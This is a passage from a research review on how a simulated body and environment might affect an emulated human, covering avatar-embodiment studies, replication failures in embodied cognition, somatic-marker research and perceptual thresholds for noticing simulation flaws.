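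### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similar average effects. The first covered 46 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the type of avatar and the person's response, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect match. The second covered 56 and found 0.23. Suppose half of a group get tall avatars and half get short ones, and confidence follows a normal curve in each half. With a correlation of 0.24, a random person with a tall avatar would act more confidently than a random person with a short one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if avatars made no difference.

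Individual results in the first meta-analysis ranged from 0.02 to 0.76. The variance across the full set was 0.019, and the researchers expected chance to produce only 0.010 of that. The remaining 0.009 implies that the true effect typically differs by almost 0.1 from one experiment to another, so some avatars probably have hardly any influence and others a good deal. The researchers nevertheless concluded that they had explained nearly all of the variation between experiments.

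The experiments also showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. They averaged 84 participants, and the smaller ones reported larger effects, with a correlation of −0.56 between sample size and effect. This could be because small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished, although small experiments may also have used better equipment. A standard correction for missing studies lowered the average effect to 0.18, which would reduce the 64 percent to 60.

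In *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025) nevertheless count the influence of avatars among the field's most dependable results, and add that it is stronger in headsets than on flat screens. Bailenson helped discover the effect, but the team consulted 11 other specialists and dropped some candidate findings that the specialists doubted.

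Some attempts to find the effect have failed. *Web-Based VR Experiments Powered by the Crowd* (2018) calls the evidence mixed and mentions an experiment on two-person conversations whose results did not fit the prediction. Martin Coesel and colleagues cite two studies in which the avatar's gender did not affect behaviour, and suggest that people's attitudes to gender are too complicated for a simple stereotype to change how they behave.

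Few experiments have measured how long the effect lasts. Only five of the 46 recorded behaviour after people had stopped using the avatar, which was too few for the researchers to compare with the rest.

### Adults in a child's body

Mel Slater's group in Barcelona has made stronger claims, using headsets and full-body tracking. In 2013 Banakou, Groten and Slater put 30 adults in the virtual body of a four-year-old child and in an adult body shrunk to the same height. People felt equally strongly that each body was theirs. They overestimated the size of objects in both, but by about twice as much in the child's body. In the child's body they were also quicker to associate themselves with childlike qualities than with adult ones. For another 16 people, the virtual body moved independently of their own. In this group the feeling of ownership disappeared, and so did the differences between the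 two bodies' effects.

Height can't explain this result, because eye level was the same in both bodies. Self-perception doesn't explain it easily either, since people had nothing to do except look at themselves. But they could see that they had a child's body and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

The result held up in a later experiment with older participants, though Banakou and Slater also worked on that one. *A registered replication study on body-ownership, perceptions, and attitudes* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2024) criticizes the original for having too few participants, unvalidated questionnaires and no control for what participants expected. The researchers planned a much larger partial replication, with a 95 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. A journal accepted the plan in July 2024, before they had any results, so the results could not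 influence its decision. The child-body effect needs this sort of test before anyone relies on it.

### White participants in a black body

Several experiments have used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly and accurately people sort faces and words into groups. White people get a higher score for implicit bias if they are slower and less accurate when black faces share a group with positive words.

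Peck and colleagues (2013), in *Putting yourself in the skin of a black avatar*, tested 60 women in four groups of 15. One group had a black virtual body, one a white body and one a purple body. The fourth saw a black figure in the mirror that did not move with them. Each woman spent 12 minutes in an otherwise empty room while 12 virtual people walked past. Average racial bias fell only in the group with the black body. Since it did not fall in the group with the purple body, the strangeness of having a different body was probably not the cause.

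Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, tested for a lasting change in implicit racial bias. They gave 60 women a black or a white virtual body and had them follow a virtual tai chi teacher for 10 minutes, in one, two or three sessions. Bias fell more in the women with the black body, as measured a week before the first session and a week after the last. This is surprising because an earlier comparison of other methods for reducing implicit bias had found none whose effect lasted even for hours or days. However, bias may also have fallen somewhat whichever body people had, and each combination of body and number of sessions included only 10 women.

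Other experiments had different results. *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* found that the colour of the virtual body alone did not change implicit bias. But white participants unconsciously copied the gestures of a black virtual partner more when their own virtual body was black. In a study by Groom and colleagues, white people who did a virtual job interview in a black body showed more implicit bias afterwards than those who did it in a white body.

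The job interview suggested that a stressful setting might reverse the effect. *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias* (Banakou, Beacco and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly. In the experiment, 92 white women in black or white virtual bodies spent three minutes at a crossroads while about 80 virtual people walked by. Depending on the condition, the passers-by smiled and nodded, ignored the participant, or stared angrily and turned away. Among women who met the hostile crowd, those with a black body showed more bias than those with a white body. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* found reduced bias in a neutral scene, which fits this pattern.

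Stress doesn't explain every result, though. Lopez, Yang and colleagues, in *Investigating Implicit Gender Bias and Embodiment of White Males in Virtual Reality*, found more implicit gender bias in men with female avatars. In a later experiment on ordinary computer screens, people experienced sexist slights in a virtual workplace, and those with a female avatar ended up with less gender bias than those with a male one. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* describes an experiment in which 96 men played a game as either a woman scientist or a man, and the two groups didn't differ in implicit or explicit bias. A different body can apparently increase gender bias, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

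The hostile crowd also made women whose virtual body was white, like their own, feel less strongly that the body was theirs. Banakou's team suggest that distress makes people disown a virtual body. If so, an emulated person whose colleagues treated them coldly might come to feel detached from a body that had no technical fault.

### Einstein's body and intellectual work

A body might also change how well someone thinks. *Exploring the Effect of Cooperation in Reducing Implicit Racial Bias* mentions an experiment in which people with Albert Einstein's virtual body did better at solving puzzles than people with an ordinary body. Martin Coesel and colleagues describe similar results for creativity in people with Leonardo da Vinci's.

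These experiments were single sessions, and the novelty of being Einstein would presumably wear off, so they are weak grounds for expecting every emulated researcher to get cleverer in his body. A subtler finding may matter more for research. Buisine and colleagues asked engineers to think of uses for a new technology in public transport. Engineers whose avatars looked like inventors had more ideas centred on the technology, and those whose avatars looked like passengers had more ideas centred on users. The avatars' clothes influenced which ideas these professionals had in their own field, though neither group was necessarily thinking better.

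Some avatars may also dull the sense of danger. In an experiment by Frisanco and colleagues, people whose avatar resembled the Christian God had weaker physiological responses to a threat. An emulated person whose job is to judge risks should probably not look invulnerable.

### What a new body might do to character

Most of these experiments measured things that few people would call their values, such as a bargaining position or a reaction time. Fox, Bailenson and Tricase's experiment in *The embodiment of sexualized virtual selves* came closer than most to measuring a moral view. According to Popular Science's *Using A Sexy Video Game Avatar Makes Women Objectify Themselves*, women who played as a sexualized avatar became more likely to accept myths about rape, such as that most victims are promiscuous. A virtual body may also influence motivation. Pia and colleagues (2026) found in *It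 is a matter of size* that the size of a virtual body altered people's sensitivity to reward.

An emulated person would have the new body for years, and its effects might grow or fade in that time. They might fade if the person stopped noticing the body and so stopped drawing conclusions from it. Bailenson and colleagues warn that long use of an avatar has consequences, and cite evidence that avatars in ordinary video games can affect behaviour over time. But they say that most attempts to increase empathy by giving people another person's perspective in virtual reality have lacked long-term evidence.

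Nobody has permanently exchanged one body for another, but people do age, lose limbs and go through gender transition. Their friends generally still recognize their character, which is some reassurance. The comparison is loose because ageing takes decades, amputation can be sudden but leaves most of the body as it was, and people who transition have usually wanted the change. People in all three groups may also be treated differently afterwards, so a change in outlook need not come from the body itself.

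The evidence gives only modest support for making an emulated person's body look like the original. Resemblance does little to make people feel that a body is their own. In two experiments, people who alternated between a virtual body modelled on a scan of their own and one that looked like Sigmund Freud felt about equally strongly that each was theirs. Resemblance can even be a disadvantage, since people who had to speak in public in virtual reality were more anxious when their avatar looked like them. The voice may matter more. Adults given a child's or an adult's virtual body felt less strongly that it was theirs when its voice didn't match its age.

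The better argument for resemblance is that even a generic body has an age, a height, a sex and a skin colour, and each might nudge the person towards a stereotype. Their original appearance would at least give them the cues they lived with before the scan. No experiment has compared a person's own appearance with a generic one over months, and the known effects are small enough that an ordinary generic body would probably do little harm. But copying someone's appearance is far easier than copying their muscles or hormones, because it takes only photographs and a voice recording.

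Emulated people might want to improve on their original bodies. Someone who designed a taller body would be choosing the trait that made Yee and Bailenson's volunteers bargain harder, and customizing an avatar seems to strengthen its influence on the user.

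## Replication studies on how much thinking depends on the body

The avatar experiments changed how a body looked. A larger field, usually called embodied cognition, studies how the face, hands, posture and skin influence thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) calls cognition embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant role in it, as causes or components. If ordinary reasoning depends on the body, an emulated researcher with a crude body might reason badly even if the brain model were perfect.

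Researchers use the term for at least three different claims:

- Bodily states nudge judgement. For example, someone who is smiling might find a cartoon slightly funnier.
- The brain stores concepts partly in its sensory and motor systems. For example, understanding the word "kick" might use areas that control the leg.
- Thinking needs a body while it happens. Without one, reasoning would break down or get much worse.

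An emulated person would need a body to reason only if thinking requires one while it happens. If the body only nudges thinking, people can still think without the nudge. If concepts depend on the brain's sensory and motor areas, a whole brain emulation would copy those areas too. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who did much to develop this idea about concepts, accepts that such thinking can continue independently of the particular body that supplied the original experience.

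Most of the famous experiments tested nudges, and many of them have not held up.

### Smiling

In 1988, Strack, Martin and Stepper asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen either between their teeth, which pushes the face into something like a smile, or with their lips, which produces a pout. On a scale from 0 to 9, the smiling group rated the cartoons' funniness 5.14 on average and the pouting group rated it 4.32. People presumably didn't realize they were smiling, so the result suggested that signals from the face can affect emotion without the person noticing. The claim about facial expressions and mood in the Gizmodo interview relies partly on this experiment.

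Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016, *Registered Replication Report*) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with a shared protocol. Among the 1,894 people they analysed, the average difference was 0.03 points, compared with 0.82 in the original study, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. No laboratory found a difference as large as the original. The researchers had filmed everyone to check how they held the pen, and some psychologists suspected that the camera made people self-conscious, which hid the effect.

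Supporters and critics of the idea, including Strack, then designed a new test together. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 3,878 people in 19 countries, who took part online without a camera. Each person held a happy expression and a neutral one for five seconds each, rating their happiness from 1 to 7 after both. Some copied photographs of actors, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some used the pen. The main analysis included only the 1,504 people who passed several checks, including showing no sign of having guessed the study's purpose.

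Copying a smile raised happiness by 0.49 points compared with a neutral face, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Moving particular facial muscles raised it by 0.40 points. Holding a pen in the mouth raised it by only 0.04, which could easily be chance, but the effect was 0.14 and statistically clear when the researchers relaxed their criteria. Overall, posing raised happiness about as much as looking at mildly pleasant photographs, but it didn't measurably reduce anger or anxiety.

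Facial expressions do seem to affect mood a little, but it's less clear that signals from the muscles are responsible. People who copied a smile knew they were smiling and may have inferred that they were happy, much as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. An emulated person might then get the same small lift from deciding to smile, even if their face sent no signals back. Alternatively, muscle signals may matter, and the pen task may have worked badly because holding a pen in the teeth also uses the muscles for biting. Coles and colleagues found larger effects in people who said their expression felt genuine, which fits either explanation.

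Nobody knows whether losing such a small effect would matter over years. The losses could add up, but many members of Coles's team doubted that smiling exercises could do much for well-being, because looking at pleasant pictures has never become a serious treatment either.

### Power poses, warm cups and clean hands

Carney, Cuddy and Yap made bolder claims from their 2010 experiment on "power posing". According to von Götz and Brohmer's *Power Posing*, 42 people held either two expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or two cramped ones, for a minute each. Those in expansive poses felt more powerful and more often gambled $2 for a chance at a bigger reward. Their testosterone rose and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell.

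Ranehill and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, tested this with 200 people. A computer gave the instructions, so the experimenter didn't know who held which pose. People in expansive poses again felt more powerful, by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, or 0.34 standard deviations. But the poses had no significant effect on either hormone, on gambling, or on willingness to compete. In 2016 Carney announced that she no longer believed the effects were real.

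Neuroscience News' *If You Stand Like Superman or Wonder Woman, Would You Feel Stronger?* summarizes a later meta-analysis by Robert Körner and colleagues, which covered 88 studies and 9,779 people. The average effect of posture was 0.35 standard deviations, which means a random person in the more expansive or upright position would score higher than a random person in the other about 60 percent of the time. The effect appeared in what people reported and did, but not in their physiology, and publication bias or a few extreme results may have inflated the effects on behaviour. Effects were also larger in studies without a cover story, which suggests that some people responded as they thought the experimenters wanted. Few studies included a neutral pose, so the difference may arise because slumping makes people feel worse, not because standing tall makes them feel better. If so, a simulated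 body stuck in a slump would be more of a concern for an emulated person than one that never takes an expansive pose.

The evidence on warmth is weaker still. In 2008, Williams and Bargh reported that people who had held a hot cup of coffee judged a stranger's personality to be warmer. In a second experiment, people who had held a hot therapeutic pad more often chose a reward for someone else rather than themselves. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.31, but the experiments included only 41 and 53 people. *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* repeated both experiments with 128 and 177 people and found correlations of −0.03 and 0.02. In these repeats, neither the participants nor the experimenters they dealt with knew which condition the participant was in. *Replication of “Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth”* reports that three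 other laboratories repeated the pad experiment with a total of 861 people and none found the effect.

Zhong and Liljenquist claimed in 2006 that guilt makes people want to wash, and that washing relieves the guilt. In one of their experiments, people who had copied out a story about a misdeed found cleaning products more desirable than did people who had copied out one about a good deed. In another, people recalled something unethical they had done, and some then cleaned their hands with a wipe. Of those who cleaned their hands, 41 percent offered to help a student with a research project, compared with 74 percent of those who didn't.

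Earp, Everett and colleagues, in *Out, damned spot*, repeated the experiment on cleaning products with larger samples from several countries and never found the effect. *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing* (2018), a meta-analysis of 15 studies, found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations, but no significant effect in studies by independent researchers. The experiment on hand cleaning has a slightly better record. FORRT's *Washing Away Your Sins* lists four failed attempts to repeat the 2006 work and one success. In the successful one, cleaning made people with obsessive-compulsive disorder less willing to help, but they may respond to washing differently from most people.

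The theory doesn't make a firm prediction about moral judgement either. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* discusses the suggestion that washing their hands makes people feel virtuous and so judge others more harshly, but in an earlier experiment people who had washed judged others more leniently.

Together, these replications weaken the case that small bodily cues influence what people think and decide. An emulated person whose simulated coffee had no temperature would probably not become less friendly towards colleagues. But every participant had a body, so the replications didn't test what happens without one. People's thinking could depend heavily on having a body even if the temperature of their hands didn't affect it.

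### Sentences about movement

In 2002, Glenberg and Kaschak tested whether people use their motor system to understand language. Thirty-five people read sentences and pressed a button if a sentence made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others movement away. To reach the button, people had to move their hand towards or away from their body. They started moving sooner when the two directions matched. The effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9 percent of the average response time of 1.8 seconds. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect.

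Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a large attempt to repeat their experiment. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, analysed 1,278 people from 18 laboratories, who listened to the sentences through headphones. They decided beforehand that an effect below 2.5 percent would be too small to support the theory. Among native English speakers, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.4 percent, and no laboratory found a significant effect in either direction. Morey and colleagues tested only one version of the experiment, and they warn against rejecting the whole theory because that version failed.

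Brain imaging provides better evidence that motor areas take part in language. In a 2004 experiment, Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller found that reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated parts of the motor system close to those that move the tongue, fingers and feet. Electrical recordings from the scalp have shown related activity. But the amount of activity doesn't show to what extent understanding depends on it. The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argue that activity could spread to motor areas after a person has understood the word. They point to patients with brain damage who can no longer use a tool properly but can still name it and describe what it is for. On that evidence, people can have much of a concept without motor areas, though those areas may enrich it.

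Either way, this is evidence about the brain, and an emulated person would have the motor areas for "kick" even if the simulated legs were crude. A more worrying possibility is that those areas would change over years without normal movement, and the person would lose part of the concept as a result. KS, who was born without feeling in her body, has a law degree, so rich bodily sensation doesn't seem necessary even for acquiring abstract concepts.

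Studies of gesture give better evidence that moving the body can help with thinking. In experiments Chu and Kita published in 2011, people had to imagine how objects would look after rotating. Those encouraged to gesture solved more of the problems than either those who were free to gesture or those who had to keep their hands still. When the researchers later stopped everyone from gesturing, the people who had gestured earlier still did better. They seem to have learned a method by gesturing that they could then use without it.

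Other experiments have found that people remember more of an unrelated list if they gesture while explaining a maths problem, perhaps because gesturing leaves more of their memory free. The size of the benefit depends on the task, and people can solve many such problems with their hands still. Simulated hands that moved on command would be worth having for an emulated researcher. The hands might not need detailed touch, since Waterman still gestures although he can't feel his.

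### Gut feelings and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio doubted that anyone could convincingly fake a body's signals for a brain in a vat. He also proposed that people need bodily feelings to make good decisions. He based this "somatic marker hypothesis" on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients often kept their intelligence and memory but made disastrous choices about money, work and friends. One spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment.

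According to the somatic marker hypothesis, the body reacts when a choice turns out badly, for example with a racing heart or a tight stomach. The ventromedial cortex learns to associate that reaction with the kind of situation that led to it. When a similar choice comes up, this area triggers the reaction again. The resulting feeling, called a somatic marker, steers the person away from the bad option before they have thought through the arguments. Someone without these markers would have to reason through every decision.

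Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study these patients. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from a $100 deck pay $1,000 and carry $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from a $50 deck pay $500 and carry $250 in penalties, a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the $50 decks, but the patients kept choosing the $100 ones.

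In 1997 the same group measured sweating in 10 healthy people and six patients as they played, and regularly stopped the game to ask what they knew about it. The healthy players started sweating when about to choose from a bad deck, and started avoiding those decks, before they could explain why. Three of them chose well without ever working out which decks were bad. None of the patients sweated in advance, and the three who worked out which decks were bad still chose badly.

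This seemed to show that the body signals the right choice before the person consciously knows it. In 2004 Maia and McClelland challenged that conclusion in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. The original questions had been open-ended, so a player with a useful but incomplete idea might not have mentioned it. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players detailed questions about each deck, including what they expected it to pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to explain their choices, and they reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Their results can therefore explain why healthy people do well without an unconscious signal from the body.

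Bechara and colleagues replied that knowing which decks are bad can't fully explain people's choices, because some patients knew and still chose badly. But those patients' main difficulty may be in reversing a preference. The $100 decks start with several wins and no penalties, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the penalties came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. The sweating before a choice may also have been a reaction to how much was at stake, rather than to whether the deck was bad. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses, and people then sweated more before choosing from the good decks.

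These patients had damaged brains and intact bodies, the opposite of an emulated person with an accurate brain model and a crude body. Two small experiments are closer to that case. In 2001 North and O'Carroll gave the Iowa gambling task to people with injuries high in the spinal cord, who had lost much of the feedback from their bodies. They did about as well as healthy people. In 2004 Heims and colleagues found that patients with pure autonomic failure, whose hearts and sweat glands hardly respond to emotion, weren't impaired either. This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that people need bodily reactions in the moment to make good decisions.

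Damasio's theory can accommodate these results because it also includes an "as-if body loop", in which the brain activates its own map of a bodily reaction without involving the body. An accurate emulation would copy this loop and the associations the person had learned before the scan. An emulated researcher could then keep a trained sense of which plans were dangerous, but might be slower to learn to sense new kinds of danger if the simulated body never reacted to anything.

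The patients in these two experiments also kept some bodily signals, including those from the vagus nerve after a spinal injury and those from the skin and muscles in autonomic failure. Nobody has given the gambling task to a person with no bodily signals. Even a normal score from such a person would reflect only one session of 100 cards, and poor judgement about work or friends might take months to show.

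## Perception experiments on which flaws in a simulation people notice

Perception researchers make things slightly blurred, late or distorted and ask whether people can tell, whereas the experiments on warm cups and power poses looked for bodily influences that people don't notice. The perception results suggest how accurate a simulated body and environment would have to be for people not to notice the flaws. Keeping someone well may require a different level of accuracy.

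### Thresholds and d-prime

Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues studied redirected walking, a trick that lets people explore a large virtual world in a small room (*Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, 2010). The headset turns the scene slightly as a person walks. The person corrects their course without realizing it, and walks in an arc while believing they are going straight.

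In one experiment, people in a virtual model of the city of Münster turned on the spot until the view had rotated by 90 degrees. The software scaled the rotation, so their real turn was between 60 and 180 degrees. They then had to say whether the virtual turn had been smaller or greater than the real one, guessing if they were unsure. An earlier experiment had let people answer "or not", and those who were unsure may have favoured that answer.

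Someone who can't tell the difference will be right half the time by guessing. The researchers therefore set the detection threshold at 75 percent correct, halfway between chance and a perfect score. People can still notice a flaw at this threshold some of the time, since someone who noticed it on half the trials and guessed on the rest would score 75 percent.

When people say whether a scene is flawed, the share of flaws they report depends partly on how suspicious they are. The sensitivity index d-prime (d′), which Michal's team used to score heartbeat perception, largely avoids this problem by comparing the rate of hits (flawed scenes called flawed) with the rate of false alarms (good scenes called flawed). Someone who calls 54 percent of flawed scenes and 50 percent of good ones flawed has a d′ of 0.1, barely better than guessing. Rates of 69 and 31 percent give a d′ of about 1, and rates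 of 93 and 7 percent give about 3. When people pick the flawed scene out of two, the threshold of 75 percent correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.95.

### The limits of each sense

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, put a screen on rails and moved it towards and away from 18 people to find the finest pattern they could detect. At the centre of gaze, the average limit for black and white was 94 pixels per degree of view, well above the 60 that people in the display industry often assume. Much of this limit comes from blur in the eye. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, 16 people could make out details equivalent to roughly 126 to 175 pixels per degree once the researchers had corrected this blur. If engineers sent a picture to a simulated retina without simulating the eye's blur, an emulated person might see more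 sharply than before and notice pixels that a living eye would miss.

How fast a light must flicker before it looks steady depends on the image. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, found that an evenly lit patch looked steady above about 65 cycles a second. When the patch was split into a bright half and a dark half that kept swapping, the median viewer saw flicker up to about 500 cycles a second. The likely cause is the eye's quick jumps, which sweep the edge between the halves across the retina. Ordinary scenes don't keep swapping light and dark in this way, so an emulated person wouldn't need hundreds of pictures a second to avoid this effect.

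If the picture lags behind a head movement, the scene seems to slide before it settles. Adelstein, Lee and Ellis (2003), in *Head Tracking Latency in Virtual Environments*, concluded that people detect delay at least partly through this sliding. Jerald (2010), in *Scene-Motion- and Latency-Perception Thresholds for Head-Mounted Displays*, simulated a headset with no effective delay, then added delay. The most sensitive participant could distinguish delays that differed by only about 3 milliseconds, far less than the delays that clearly weaken body ownership. Modern headsets usually have a delay of 12 to 60 milliseconds. For an emulated person, delay should be measured in experienced time. If the emulation ran at a tenth of the speed of a living brain, a computing delay of 30 milliseconds would feel like 3.

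People tolerate a larger mismatch between sight and sound, especially if the sound is late. In *The Detection of Auditory Visual Desynchrony*, Dixon and Spitz (1980) showed people films in which the sound slowly drifted out of sync with the picture. Viewers noticed the mismatch sooner in a film of a hammer than in a film of someone speaking. Late sound is familiar from everyday life, since sound takes a tenth of a second to travel 34 metres.

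Skedung, Arvidsson and colleagues (2013), in *Feeling Small*, found that people could feel the difference between a smooth surface and one with wrinkles about 10 nanometres high. A virtual desk may not need a surface modelled to the nanometre, because a moving finger feels friction and vibration, and software could generate a suitable pattern of both for each material.

To study the sense of balance, Grabherr, Nicoucar and colleagues (2008) rotated seven people in the dark (*Vestibular thresholds for yaw rotation about an earth-vertical axis as a function of frequency*). Benson, Spencer and Stott (1986) did a similar experiment with movement in a straight line. Vision also affects how people judge a turn. *On Rotation Gains Within and Beyond Perceptual Limitations for Seated VR* (2022) cites an experiment in which seated people were about twice as tolerant of a scene that turned with their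 head as of one that turned against it.

| Flaw or signal | What people can just detect | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse detail at the centre of gaze | Less than 94 pixels per degree | Patterns on a sliding screen | Ashraf and colleagues |
| Flicker in even light | Up to about 65 cycles a second | People adjusted background light until they just saw flicker | Davis and colleagues |
| Flicker at a sharp edge | Up to about 500 cycles a second | Same method | Davis and colleagues |
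| Delay between head movement and image | A difference of about 3 milliseconds, for the most sensitive person | Added delay in a simulated headset | Jerald |
| Speech out of step with the picture | Sound 131 milliseconds early or 258 late | Button press as the sound drifted | Dixon and Spitz |
| Hammer blow out of step with the picture | Sound 75 milliseconds early or 188 late | Same method | Dixon and Spitz |
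| Fine surface texture | Wrinkles about 10 nanometres high | Comparison of surfaces by touch | Skedung and colleagues |
| Head rotation in the dark | 0.6 degrees a second for a one-second movement, 2.8 for a 20-second one | Forced choice between left and right | Grabherr and colleagues |
| Horizontal acceleration | About 0.06 metres per second squared | People reported the direction of movement | Benson and colleagues |
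| Scene that turns during a head turn | 11.2 percent with the head, 5.2 percent against it | Scene on a screen, seated viewers | *On Rotation Gains Within and Beyond Perceptual Limitations for Seated VR* |
| Real turn that differs from the visible one | 49 percent more or 20 percent less | Forced choice after a virtual turn of 90 degrees | Steinicke and colleagues |
| Stretched or shortened walk | Visible distance 26 percent longer or 14 percent shorter than the real one | Forced choice after a virtual walk of 5 metres | Steinicke and colleagues |
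| Bent path that looks straight | An arc with a radius of about 22 metres | Forced choice between left and right | Steinicke and colleagues |

These figures are rough. For bent paths, Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola (2025) list threshold radii from about 6 metres to 24 metres in *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR*. Some of the spread comes from the measuring procedure. In *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues (2016) got 6.4 metres with one procedure and 11.6 metres with another. *ARC* (2021) adds that thresholds may differ greatly between people. Lighting may matter less, since people in *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025) judged scaled turns about equally well in bright and dim scenes.

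The walking thresholds also depend on a mismatch between the path a headset wearer sees and the path their muscles and inner ears register. An emulated person has no real room to walk in, so software could make a walk look and feel exactly as long as it should. The thresholds would matter if the body and environment simulations disagreed. For example, if the legs took a 75-centimetre step, the scene could move between about 65 and 94 centimetres without most people reliably noticing.

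### What people miss

People in threshold experiments know there may be a flaw and are looking for it. According to the University of Hamburg's *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, people are quite good at detecting redirection when they concentrate on it and have nothing else to do. Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola cite evidence that a demanding task makes redirection harder to notice.

*Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion* (Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne, 2004) measured how much attention affects whether people notice a limb changing length. Viewers watched a two-segment animated arm whose hand moved around a circle. Those who knew what kind of change to expect could detect a lengthening of 2.7 percent. When the changes were less predictable, the threshold rose to 5.6 percent. Other viewers had to count how often the hand reversed direction, and reported any change in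 length only afterwards. If the arm changed slowly over four seconds, it had to grow by 6.9 percent or shrink by 19.7 percent for them to notice. When they instead counted the reversals of a faint dot elsewhere on the screen, the thresholds rose to 17.6 and 23.3 percent.

Relying on this experiment, Sandberg and Bostrom write that people accept changes of 20 percent in the length of "objects" when they aren't paying direct attention, and 3 percent when they are. They conclude that engineers have a lot of leeway. But the only object was a stick-like arm on a screen, and the higher figure applies mainly to slow shrinking. On the other hand, even the distracted viewers knew that the arm would change. Someone working in a virtual office would have no such warning and might miss more. The leeway is probably wide for a chair across the room and much narrower for the person's own arm, because someone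 whose arm shrank by a fifth would fall short when reaching for things.

People can also miss large changes. Change blindness is the failure to see a change that would be obvious if one were looking at the right thing, often because a blink or an eye movement hides the moment it happens. Harrison and colleagues point out that people can miss large changes that happen repeatedly, even when they know that something in the scene is changing. They also describe an experiment in which people tracking moving objects failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Designers of redirected walking already rotate the scene during blinks and eye jumps. An emulation's software could detect exactly when the simulated eyes closed or moved, and swap a coarse object for a detailed one at that moment.

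People see most of the visual field coarsely. Ashraf's team found that the resolution limit for black-and-white patterns falls from 94 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze to about 41 at 10 degrees away and 22 at 20 degrees. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* treats the whole visual field as roughly 200 degrees wide and 120 high. Drawing all of it at 94 pixels per degree would take about 212 million pixels. If the field is treated as flat, the software would need about 15 million pixels, or 14 times fewer, to draw everything within 10 degrees of the gaze at 94 pixels per degree, the ring out to 20 degrees at 41, and the rest at 22. That total would roughly double for someone with unusually good side vision, who might see 35 pixels per degree at 20 degrees. Colour could be coarser still, because the limits for colour patterns fall almost fivefold within the first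 10 degrees.

### Many looks at the same flaw

Most threshold experiments last an hour or so, but an emulated person might see the same desk every day for years. Suppose each look gives a noisy impression with a standard deviation of 1, and a flaw shifts the average impression by d′. After n looks the shifts add up to n × d′. If the errors are independent they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only to √n. So

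d′ after n looks = (n × d′) ÷ √n = d′ × √n

A flaw with a d′ of 0.1 is practically invisible on a single look. After 100 looks its d′ is 1, about the usual threshold, and after 900 looks it is 3, which is hard to miss. Those 900 looks take 15 hours at one a minute, or about two and a half years at one a day.

This is the worst case for the engineers. It assumes that the person knows what to look for and adds up the evidence perfectly, when in fact people forget most of what they glance at. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who remembers their old desk as slightly too wide will make the same mistake every time they look at the new one. If the errors in any two looks have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

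d′ after n looks = d′ × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With a correlation of only 0.01 between looks, the same flaw's detectability reaches 0.71 after 100 looks and 0.95 after 900, and it never exceeds 1. Repeated looks are more likely to reveal a flaw when the person can compare two things directly, such as a hand they see and a hand they feel, because they aren't relying on an old memory.

### Getting used to a steady flaw

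People also adapt to visual distortions. Someone who puts on prism glasses that shift the view by 10 degrees at first misses what they reach for by about that much, but their aim improves after a number of attempts. In early 20th-century experiments, people learned to walk and cycle while wearing glasses that turned their view upside down.

In *Shrinking Circles*, Bölling, Stein and colleagues (2019) tested whether people adapt to redirected walking. Participants walked back and forth 150 times in about 20 minutes on a path that looked straight, but they were walking an arc that always bent to the right, with a radius of 9.6 metres. Afterwards, an arc with a radius of 12 metres felt straight to them. Before the training, they could reliably detect a rightward arc with a radius of 7.7 metres, but afterwards the arc had to be tighter, with a radius of 5.4 metres. Leftward arcs became easier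 to notice, and the threshold rose from 11 metres to 22. The training had shifted people's sense of "straight" without making them worse at telling one curve from another.

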